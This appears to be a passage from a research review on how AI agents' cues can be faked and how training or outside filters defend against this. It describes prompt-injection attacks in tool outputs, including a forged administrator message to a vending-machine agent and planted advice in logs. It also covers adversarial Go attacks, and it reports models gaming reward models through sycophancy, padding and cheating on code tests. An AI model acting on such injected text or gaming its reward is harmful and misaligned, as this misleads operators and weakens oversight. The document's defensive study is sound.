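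### Cues that cost more to fake

An agent can give more weight to a cue that is hard to fake. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) distinguished *indices*, such as age, which a job applicant cannot change, from *signals*, such as education, which an applicant can acquire by spending time and money. An employer can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if it is harder to acquire for those who lack the quality the employer wants.

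In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get y* units if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if it is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't make them more productive.

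Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the general condition. If passing the bar brings a reward R, and each unit of the signal costs c₁ to those without the quality and c₂ to those with it, the bar e* must satisfy

R ÷ c₁ < e* < R ÷ c₂

For the maintenance agent, the quality is a real fault and the signal is a run of errors. An outsider has to pay to produce errors that a faulty server produces anyway, but this difference in cost may be too small to deter faking. Suppose a needless shutdown is worth 1,000 to an outsider, and faking the errors costs 50 an hour. The agent would have to see more than 20 hours of errors before shutting the server down to make the fake unprofitable. If a real fault costs the operator 10 an hour and repairing it is worth 100, waiting more than 10 hours costs more than the repair is worth, so no waiting time both deters the outsider and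 makes the repair worthwhile. If the errors cost the outsider 400 an hour, waiting three hours is enough.

### Gaming and improvement

Sellers may respond to a rule by making better products instead of buying reviews. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response *improvement* if it changes what the decision-maker cares about, and *gaming* if it changes only the decision. In the paper's example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, and gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. The company's records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

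Miller and colleagues prove that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve this causal problem. Suppose someone has such a method and wants to know whether A causes B or B causes A. They can use it to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, the method finds a rule, assuming that some change to a cause always improves its effect. If B causes A, changing A doesn't affect B, so the method reports failure. They could therefore use the method to find the direction of every causal link, which they generally couldn't do from observational data alone.

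An agent may have reason to consider symptoms as well as causes. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a symptom can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom includes changing the cause. For example, a seller may find it cheaper to fix a bad battery than to keep buying reviews.

By these definitions, an outsider who sends bad requests to a healthy server is gaming. An outsider who crashes the server changes its true state, as improvement does, but makes that state worse.

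An operator can learn by experiment which readings are easy to fake. Engineers could break a test server on purpose and record which readings change, then try to produce each of those readings on a healthy server and note how much effort it takes. Those effort estimates would also help the operator decide how often to check.

### How often to check before acting

The agent could check some alarms before acting on them, for instance by asking an engineer to look at the server. Game theorists study this kind of problem as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

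Suppose again that a needless shutdown is worth 1,000 to an outsider. A check always exposes a fake, and the outsider then loses only what the fake cost.

| Outsider's choice | Profit if the agent doesn't check | Profit if it does | Share of alarms to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake a fault for 50 | 950 | −50 | More than 95% |
| Fake a fault for 400 | 600 | −400 | More than 60% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – |

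If the agent checks a share p of alarms, the cheaper fake earns 950 × (1 − p) − 50 × p on average, or 950 − 1,000p, which is negative when p is above 0.95. The general formula in von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, reduces here to

p* = gain if unchecked ÷ (gain if unchecked + loss if checked)

Randomly checking 95% of alarms saves so little that the operator might as well check them all, but if only 60% are checked, the agent can act immediately on the other two in five.

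The check must also be reliable. If an engineer recognises only 80% of fakes, the agent has to check 75% of alarms to deter the outsider who pays 400. Even if the agent checked every alarm, the outsider who pays 50 would still make an average profit of 150.

Punishment reduces the number of checks needed. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty as two things a government can set to prevent crime. If an exposed outsider also had to pay a fine of 1,000, the threshold for the cheaper fake would fall from 95% to 47.5%. But many outsiders are anonymous, and the operator may only be able to block an account.

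The operator also needs to commit to its checks. If fakes become rare, most checks only delay real repairs, so the operator is tempted to cut them, and faking becomes worthwhile again. In von Stengel's model, if neither side commits, the inspector checks at the threshold rate and the other party still breaks the rule some of the time. If the inspector announces that rate and binds itself to it, for example by using a roulette wheel to decide when to inspect, the other party obeys. In practice the operator would set the rate slightly above the threshold, so that obeying is strictly better than breaking the rule.

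### What a second cue adds

The operator could instead give the agent a second cue. Take the faked alarm from the first section, and suppose the agent also sends a test request from inside the company's network. The request fails in 90% of hours with a fault and 1% of normal ones, and within each kind of hour its failures have nothing to do with the alarm. Over 10,000 hours, of which 100 have a fault, the counts are:

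| Agent acts on | Useful interventions | Needless ones | Share that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone, no fakes | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| Alarm alone, faked | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Both cues, only the alarm faked | 86 | 20 | 81% |
| Both cues, both faked together | 86 | 1,980 | 4% |

The second cue more than makes up for the fakes, but only if the outsider can't influence it. If the same flood of requests sets off the alarm and makes the test request fail, the failed test adds no independent evidence. For the same reason, one gauge that doesn't respond to public traffic could be more useful than ten that all do.

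A second cue may help even if an outsider can fake it, because faking both cues costs more. If faking the alarm costs 50 and making the test request fail costs another 350, an outsider must spend 400 to fake a convincing fault, and the share of alarms the agent has to check falls from 95% to 60%.

### Wrong costs, other motives and repeated attempts

These calculations assume that the operator knows what a fake costs. If the operator assumes 400 and checks 60% of alarms, but a fake actually costs 50, an outsider makes an average profit of 350 per attempt. Underestimating the cost is safer because it only leads to unnecessary checks.

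Experiments on spam show how much the costs of gaming matter. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 user tips from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Even with deliberately inaccurate costs, it beat a standard classifier when spammers did even a little gaming. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated the set-up with simulated gaming. A classifier that ignored gaming got 81% right on unaltered data, but only about 54% once spammers could adapt, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that used the right costs restored accuracy to about 80%, unless those costs were too close to linear, the form that Hardt's method assumes.

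Outsiders may also not calculate as they do in the models. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that finding the exact best response to an uncertain rule can take exponentially many queries. Most outsiders will settle for something that works, as the Norwegian traders did, and that is enough to cause harm. An outsider who misjudges the odds may fake a fault even when doing so loses money on average. Others have aims that are hard to value in money. The San Francisco protesters wanted attention, and a check that exposed their cones might have brought them more of it.

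Many outsiders can also try more than once. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other party may break the rule several times. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. The best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other party plans or has already got away with. That would suit an operator, who may never learn which past alarms were fake. But even a committed inspector deters violations only while inspections remain.

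An outsider who can return under another name after being exposed can use up the checks on purpose. Suppose an engineer has time for ten checks a night and the agent acts on every later alarm unchecked. Ten fake alarms at 50 each use up the checks and cost the outsider 500. The eleventh costs 50 and earns 1,000, which leaves a total profit of 450, and every fake after that adds 950.

### What honest parties lose

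All of these measures also hurt people who fake nothing. When the school raised its bar to 149 books, it admitted the right families, but deserving families with 100 to 148 books had to buy books they didn't read to get in. When the maintenance agent waits for two cues, it acts on about 86 real faults instead of 95. Miller and colleagues warn that rules designed only to prevent gaming can be too conservative and impose social costs.

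Signalling can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a fifth of the workers in Spence's example are less productive. Without signals, an employer would pay everyone the average, 1.8. With a bar of 1.2 units of education, the less productive workers earn 1, and the others earn 2 but spend 0.6 on education, which leaves them with 1.4.

Honest sellers lose in Frankel and Kartik's model too. Suppose the average γ is 1. At the best weight of 0.59, the average seller then inflates its rating by 0.59, so an honest seller whose product is one point better than average appears only 0.41 points better. The platform multiplies that difference by 0.59 and credits the product with 0.24 points above average. The platform's estimates are as accurate overall as they can be, but an honest seller with a good product now has a reason to start buying reviews.

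## What training makes the proxies harder to exploit?

Waiting for more evidence and checking alarms both slow down honest repairs, and neither changes what the agent has learned. Better training might change it, so that the agent relies on something other than the cue or an outsider has to produce a more complete fake. But training could also just teach the agent to recognise attacks its developers have already seen. That is much easier to achieve, but of little use against an outsider who adapts.

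### Practice where the cue and the goal part

The CoinRun agent ran right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. The obvious remedy is to train it on levels where the coin is somewhere else, but then somebody has to know that position is the problem and supply enough of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that finds such levels without anyone naming the proxy in advance. It relies on *regret*, the gap between the best score any policy could get on a level and the score the agent gets:

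regret of π on level θ = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected reward under the true goal, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Ordinary training optimizes the agent's average score. *Minimax regret* training uses a second program to pick the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to reduce its regret on those levels.

As the first section explained, ordinary training can end with an agent that always runs right if the coin is out of place in only one level in a thousand. But that agent's regret on the odd level can be as high as 1, the maximum reward for any level. Running right leaves no regret on the other 999 levels, so a program that picks levels for high regret keeps picking the odd one until the agent learns to look for the coin.

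Picking the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well, because some mazes have no solution and every agent scores zero on them. These mazes would crowd out the useful levels. Picking the levels with the highest regret avoids this, because an unsolvable maze has zero regret when no agent could have done better.

In theory, if the agent's training comes within ε of the ideal, its score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the levels the second program could choose from. An outsider who can produce a misleading situation at will changes only that mix. If the situation was among the possible levels, the outsider gains almost nothing, even by producing it every time.

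The experiments used three small maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the goal, from one in ten to one in 100,000. Ordinary training taught the agent the right goal only when these levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method they tried worked at 1%, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced method, which also creates new levels by editing existing ones, taught the agent the right goal in all three games even at one in 100,000.

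That last result used information that most operators would lack. Measuring regret requires the best possible score on each level, which an algorithm found here by solving every maze exactly. A more realistic version used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level. In the chest game, this made the same advanced method do worse than ordinary training. The levels that mattered had few chests, so the agent rarely did well on them by luck, and the program had no evidence that a better score was possible.

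The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare situations that training usually neglects, an assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may fail in practice. For the maintenance agent, a simulator would have to include healthy servers with alarms sounding and score a needless restart as a mistake. An operator could build that, but it is much harder to build a simulator that correctly scores which of two office chairs a customer would prefer.

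Training in even a perfect simulator can't help an agent that sees only a signal an outsider can fake. Suppose the agent sees only the alarm, and a needless restart and a missed fault each carry a loss of 1. Always restarting gives a regret of 1 when the alarm is fake, and never restarting gives a regret of 1 when it is real. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by restarting half the time, which gives an expected regret of ½ in either case. Training can help if the agent also has a test request that the outsider can't affect, because the agent can then learn to use the result to tell real alarms from fake ones.

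So training with minimax regret can make an agent replace a cue with a better one, provided that it can observe the better one. In the mazes, the agent could see the cheese. The researchers tested for the agent's own errors by moving the cheese, and nobody tried to deceive the trained agent. An outsider who made something else look like cheese would be faking a different cue, and these experiments don't measure how well the agent would handle that.

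### Go programs that studied their attackers

Training can also include an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the environment and the opponent together so that the agent practises on difficult combinations. The most thorough test of training against attackers comes from Go, where an attacker beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

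Go should be an easy place to fix such a weakness, because the best programs are far stronger than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and winning is an undisputed reward. A novice can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and then trained new attackers against each one.

KataGo's developer began the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained the trap. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng's team trained that attacker further against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and the extra training took only 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

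For the second defence, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through local patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This tested whether the old design was the reason Go programs failed to detect the danger to a large ring.

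None of the three survived a newly trained attacker. How often the attacker won depended heavily on how many positions the defended program examined before each move:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023) | 512 | "Gift" attack | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | Ring attack | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | Ring attack | 56% |
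| Nine-round arms race | 512 | Ring attack, trained separately | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | The same attacker | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | Ring attack from the ninth round | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring attack | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network had trained under this rule, with an input that marked the forbidden moves. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack to the training, and Tseng's team then trained the ring attacker that beat the May version.

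Nearly all the other successful attacks used the same ring but changed its size, its place on the board or the stones inside it. People find these changes slight and the new versions no harder to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one version often lost to the next. It seems to have learned the individual examples rather than what they had in common.

The arms race did increase the computing power needed for an attack. The separately trained attacker in the table had used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power when it reached 81%, but more training didn't help it against deeper search. The attacker from the ninth round did succeed against deeper search, using 26%. Few ordinary outsiders could get that much computing power in either case, and both attackers needed to query KataGo's network freely. But a human expert learned to carry out several of these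 attacks by hand, so once one well-funded attacker has found an attack, other people could copy it without the computing power.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against them all. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, so they recommend developing faster ways to find attacks. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, or using a program that keeps updating while it is under attack. No later published defence of a Go program appears to have withstood the same test.

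Results from other games are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, agents trained with an opponent were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone. But when the researchers froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it, every agent eventually lost more than half its games. In Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that an opponent trained this way gained an average of about 1.0 per round against an early version of the agent, but about 0.25 against later ones. A better opponent might have gained more, but the agent's practice against copies of itself evidently removed many of its weaknesses.

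A maintenance agent trained on recorded fake alarms will probably stop being fooled by them. But the Go results suggest that an outsider who can keep trying would soon find a differently timed burst of errors that does fool it.

### Correcting what the reward model likes

Helpful answers can't be scored by wins and losses as games of Go can, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers just because they are long or confident, the language model may learn to write them.

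He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, look for such preferences by experiment. A language model compares two answers and proposes a reason why one scored higher, for example that it breaks the solution into steps. An editing model then adds steps to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the other, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls. The researchers used both the reasons that passed and those that failed to train the explaining model to propose better ones. For one reward model, the share of reasons that passed rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o when asked directly for reasons.

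From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences, including ones for padding, polished language, repeating the user's details back to them, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. To correct these preferences, the team took pairs of answers that people had compared, added one of the six features to the answer they rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other.

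They compared this with training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The first three numeric columns show scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model rewards superficial tricks. The last two show scores on JudgeBench, which tests general judgement.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs added | Targeted pairs added | JudgeBench, original | JudgeBench, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
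| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

More training data of any kind accounts for 60% to 70% of these gains. Targeting mattered more on a second test of bias, where RM-Mistral-7B rose from 69.0 to 70.1 with ordinary pairs and to 74.5 with targeted ones. Skywork, the newest and strongest of the three, gained about one point on each test. He and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would carry over.

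A list of known preferences also goes out of date, because a language model in training may find a feature that nobody listed. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, set one model to look for them. This model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that score well with a fixed reward model while escaping a second model, the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal values, and estimates the probability A that an answer is good rather than a trick. Once the two have trained against each other, the Auditor scales down suspicious scores in an ordinary training run:

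adjusted reward = reward × A^γ

The exponent γ sets how severe the penalty is. In one test, good answers and tricks got almost the same average reward (0.91 and 0.89), but the Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for tricks. With γ = 2, a good answer with these average values keeps a reward of 0.91 × 0.89² ≈ 0.72, while a trick keeps only 0.89 × 0.21² ≈ 0.04, so a language model earns little from learning the trick.

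Beigi and colleagues tried this on three kinds of failure: giving in when a user disagrees with a correct answer (*sycophancy*), writing too much, and cheating on programming tests. For the model Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None with the reward model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| With the original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
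| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor's version was nearly as helpful as the one trained on the original rewards (78.6 against 79.2) and solved slightly more programming problems. The third row, where the reward model was retrained once on known tricks, is the closest equivalent to giving KataGo practice positions. This removed much of the problem, but the language model learned to get around the correction, and continuous auditing worked better.

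An Auditor detects some tricks it wasn't trained on better than others. One trained on sycophancy also detected padding fairly well, and one trained on padding did the same for sycophancy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these Auditors scored between 0.75 and 0.77 on each other's problem. When an Auditor trained on either of these was tested on cheating on code, or the reverse, the scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than chance. An operator would therefore need examples of each broad family of tricks. The method also can't correct a preference that the people who rated the answers really had, because the Auditor learns what a good answer is from their ratings.

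In both studies, the language model in training or the researchers' own editing program exploited the reward model, and neither study tested a deliberate outsider. Correcting the reward model would most directly benefit an operator who uses it to judge material that outsiders write, such as product descriptions, because padding or false precision would then raise a seller's score less. The benefit is less certain for an agent that was only trained on the corrected rewards. It would pad its own answers less, but it could still favor padded text written by others.

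Training a reward model not to rely on a feature it favours comes closer to replacing a cue than the Go defences did, at least when someone has identified the feature. The model must still judge quality, and that judgement has its own flaws. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and they gave the same answer different scores. Such disagreement helps show where a reward deserves less trust.

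### A reward as evidence about what the designer wants

An agent can also treat the reward its designer wrote as a clue to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. The agent considers many possible true rewards and asks of each how likely the designer would have been to write the stated one:

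P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the stated reward produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If two rewards would have led to the same behaviour in training, the stated one is no more likely to be the true one than the other, because the designer had no reason to notice the difference.

In a simple example, an agent has two sensors, A and B, which both read 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere during training. The designer uses A's reading as the reward, but B's reading or the average of the two would have worked just as well. Once deployed, the agent comes to a nearby spot where A reads 1 and B reads 0. Both sensors read 1 at another spot farther away.

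| Possible true reward | Nearby spot (A = 1, B = 0) | Distant spot (A = 1, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each | ½ | 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 |

An agent that took its reward literally would choose the nearby spot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent plans for the worst case, so it goes to the distant one.

They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target and stay off the grass. The designer had never thought of lava, and it appeared only after training. In one version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot entered it less often than a robot that took the reward literally. In another version, the cautious robot had only 50 numbers describing each square and no direct way to identify lava. It still did better than the literal robot.

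The robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which removed the evidence that something was odd. The same could happen to a maintenance agent that gets a label such as "disk failure" from its monitoring system. If the label is wrong, the agent's uncertainty about what the operator wants doesn't help, because the error is in the label.

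Nobody in Lavaland was trying to deceive the robot. Against an outsider, the method would help when a fake is incomplete. Someone who can trip sensor A but not sensor B gains nothing, and having to trip both makes deception harder, as the second cue did in the previous section. A complete fake looks just like training, so it arouses no suspicion. The method also gives outsiders a new way to keep the agent away from something, because the cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a giant pot of gold. In one version of their planning method, a robot that is very unsure about every option tries to stay where it is.

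Follow-up work tried to give the agent better evidence about the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, which is easier than writing one that suits them all, and the method combines these rewards into an estimate of the true reward. If the sensors disagree in even one environment, the designer's reward for it helps show which sensor matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected further progress to come mainly from asking the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their method and still assumes that the stated reward works well in training.

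The original method has been harder to scale up because it repeatedly solves a planning problem to work out what each reward would have led to, and it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. For language models, researchers have mostly kept the general idea of trusting a reward less where it is uncertain, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026).

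### Ranking instructions by source

Developers of language models have put more effort into the narrower problem of getting a model to ignore orders from people who have no right to give them. The usual approach is an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the model provider's system message first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and last tool outputs such as web pages and emails.

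Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be all the responses a model could give, and let Cᵢ be those that the instructions from source i allow. Going down the ranking, the model narrows its options:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

A lower-priority source can add a requirement but can't overrule a higher-priority one. If the developer wants the answer in a strict data format and the user wants it in French, the model can do both. If the user asks for a poem instead of the data format, the model ignores that request.

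Guo's team at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks of this kind, such as keeping a PIN secret or always including a certain word. A short program could check each answer, so the model couldn't earn reward by impressing a judge. During training, an attacking model wrote messages meant to make it break the rule, tried them out, and revised them. This raised the model's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but its chat answers became a little less popular.

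The training could easily have created a new proxy. If every password in training must be protected, a model can earn full reward by refusing whenever one appears. An outsider could then stall it with the word "password", much as the refusal attacks stalled safety filters. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. The model's score on new requests of this kind rose from 79% to 100%. On a similar test from another source, it fell from 91% to 90%, so the training doesn't seem to have made the model refuse too much, but it doesn't seem to have fixed over-refusal in general either.

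In July, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a larger effort, in which OpenAI trained a model to attack other models through the text and files they read. The attacker earned reward when an attack worked, while the defenders earned reward for resisting and finishing their original task. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of tricks. When it faced many different defenders, it learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each. The main training run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

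OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks, keeping the most successful half for testing. GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks and task types excluded from its training was above 50% in every category and 89% in the best one. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, a lower rate than against any earlier model tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition. One attack was initially graded as successful, but this was an error. Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

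These results are better than those of the Go defences, but the test was easier in one respect. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and could adapt to GPT-5.6 only during an attack. KataGo also did well against attackers trained on earlier versions, but lost when Tseng's team trained new ones against the final version. Until someone trains an attacker against GPT-5.6, its low figure is good evidence that the model resists a capable attacker from the previous generation, but weaker evidence that it would resist one trained against it directly.

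This work modeled deliberate outsiders, which the maze and reward-model studies did not. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unprotected files, roughly what someone who writes a web page or an email can do. The attacker could also query the target and sometimes see everything it did in response, which real outsiders can rarely do.

### Why a false fact can still get through

Almost all of this training concerned unwanted actions, such as leaking private data or running someone else's code. It leaves out false information, as the refund dispute described earlier shows. If the buyer's evidence orders the agent to pay more than the authorised total, the order conflicts with a source that has more authority, and the agent should ignore it. But if the evidence only gives a falsely high figure for the authorised total, it contains no instruction, so there is no conflict to resolve.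 An agent that believes the false figure will pay the larger sum in order to obey the operator.

The hierarchy also depends on the agent knowing who is speaking. GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. Its message included invented details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-Red also got it to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. An agent that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have done the same if it believed the message. Guo and colleagues included forged system messages in their tests, and their training made the model better at resisting them. A model can therefore learn to notice some false claims of rank, but not one that is identical to a genuine message.

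Developers could extend the training to facts. They would reward an attacking model for changing the agent's answer with a false statement, and reward the agent for keeping to the record its operator had named. The refund tests suggest this might work, since a written reminder of which records to trust roughly halved the success of attacks. Developers would need to know the right answer to every case, as in minimax regret training, and the agent would need access to the true record.

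That last requirement limited the attacker in GPT-Red's training. In some tasks the attacker could replace an image that the other model was about to read, such as a scanned financial document. Wallace and colleagues required the replacement to keep every fact and figure needed for the task. Otherwise the attacker could have made the task unsolvable by changing the figures in the only copy, and the other model could not have been rewarded for finding the right ones.

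## What do checks outside the model add?

An operator who can't retrain an agent, or doesn't trust the result, can put ordinary software around it. This software can remove outsiders' text before the agent reads it, check where a value came from before the agent acts on it, or restrict the agent to actions that somebody can undo. The agent still responds to the same cues, but outsiders have fewer ways to produce them or gain less when they do.

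### Taking visitors' words out of the logs

The false diagnoses reached repair agents through visitors' words that websites had copied into their logs. AIOpsShield, the filter that Pasquini and colleagues built in response, replaces such words. An engineer sets it up before the agent goes into service:

1. One program explores the website and lists every place where it accepts input. Engineers can add places the program missed.
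2. Another program sends faulty requests to all of these places, with a unique test string in each field that a visitor could control.
3. AIOpsShield collects the resulting logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the test string. Outsiders can write into any record that contains it.
4. A language model writes a template for each such record that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones and names each variable part, for example "username". AIOpsShield marks the parts that held the test string as untrusted.

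Once the agent is running, the filter compares each record with the templates and replaces untrusted text with a neutral label. If an error message reports that a user isn't registered, and the "username" is really a paragraph of repair advice, the agent sees only that "User#12" isn't registered. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one name appears in fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

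The online shop needed 132 templates, the social network 84 and the hotel site 12. When Pasquini's team repeated its attacks with the filter on, none succeeded. But the filter had found the vulnerable records using the same exploring and request-sending programs as the attack, so it had already covered the routes the attack would try. The team also didn't try to get around the filter. They argue that defenders have the advantage here because they can read their own source code, which outsiders usually can't.

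The filter had little effect on normal work. With no attacker present, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the test could have missed a real loss. The agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time, with or without the filter, so they couldn't reveal a loss. All twelve tasks also involved either a misconfigured port or a missing database user. An agent might need the visitor's words to diagnose other bugs, such as one that only a particular search term triggers.

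Pasquini's team concedes that an automatically written template may be wrong, and recommends that a person check each one. Some software writes records too irregular for any template. The filter also doesn't protect an agent from an attacker who can reach it another way, such as by installing a malicious tool.

AIOpsShield's biggest gap against faked cues is that it removes the planted explanation but leaves the errors. If an outsider sends a hundred bad requests, the agent still sees a hundred failures, and in the earlier tests failures alone could prompt a needless fix. The rerun with the filter counted only whether an agent recommended the attacker's chosen repair, so it would have missed any other needless repair.

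### When the outsider's text is the evidence

Removing users' text works in fault diagnosis because the text seldom helps there, but Pasquini and colleagues note that many other tasks would be impossible without it. A shopping agent that saw only "Description#7" from "Seller#3" would have little basis for choosing a product, and a refund agent has to read the buyer's account of the damage. In these settings, a check has to let the text through and limit what the agent can conclude from it.

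*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant has a platform rating of 3.9 and a rival has 4.5. The lower-rated restaurant uses the descriptive tags it controls to claim that its rating is now 4.9. A guardrail that reviews the agent's actions would probably block an instruction to "ignore other restaurants", but it approves this purchase because the user wanted to buy from the top-rated restaurant.

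PIPES is a filter that examines each part of a tool's response before the agent reads it. Each part must convey the kind of information it is supposed to and must not contradict a more trusted source. The restaurant's tags fail both tests, because tags should describe food and the platform is the authority on ratings. PIPES applies only a mechanical check to numbers and other fixed-format fields, then uses them as a reference. A language model judges the free text.

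Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES also checks their content against the agent's reason for opening them. If the agent opened its inbox to get a login code from GitHub, a code from GitHub passes, but an email from someone else about a different account may not. In the experiments, PIPES deleted any part that failed, but an operator could set it to warn the agent or refer the part to a person instead.

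The tests covered 195 attacks in six kinds of task, including food delivery, travel booking and software projects. The attacker, a language model, could rewrite one part of one response. It had up to ten attempts, and after each failure it received the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdict. The table gives averages over the six kinds of task for two agents, one built on Gemma 4 31B and one on GPT-5.6 Luna. The utility columns show how well the agents did their ordinary work when nobody attacked them.

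| Defence | Attacks that worked, Gemma | Utility, Gemma | Attacks that worked, Luna | Utility, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Review of each action | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| DRIFT (detector and plan checks) | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

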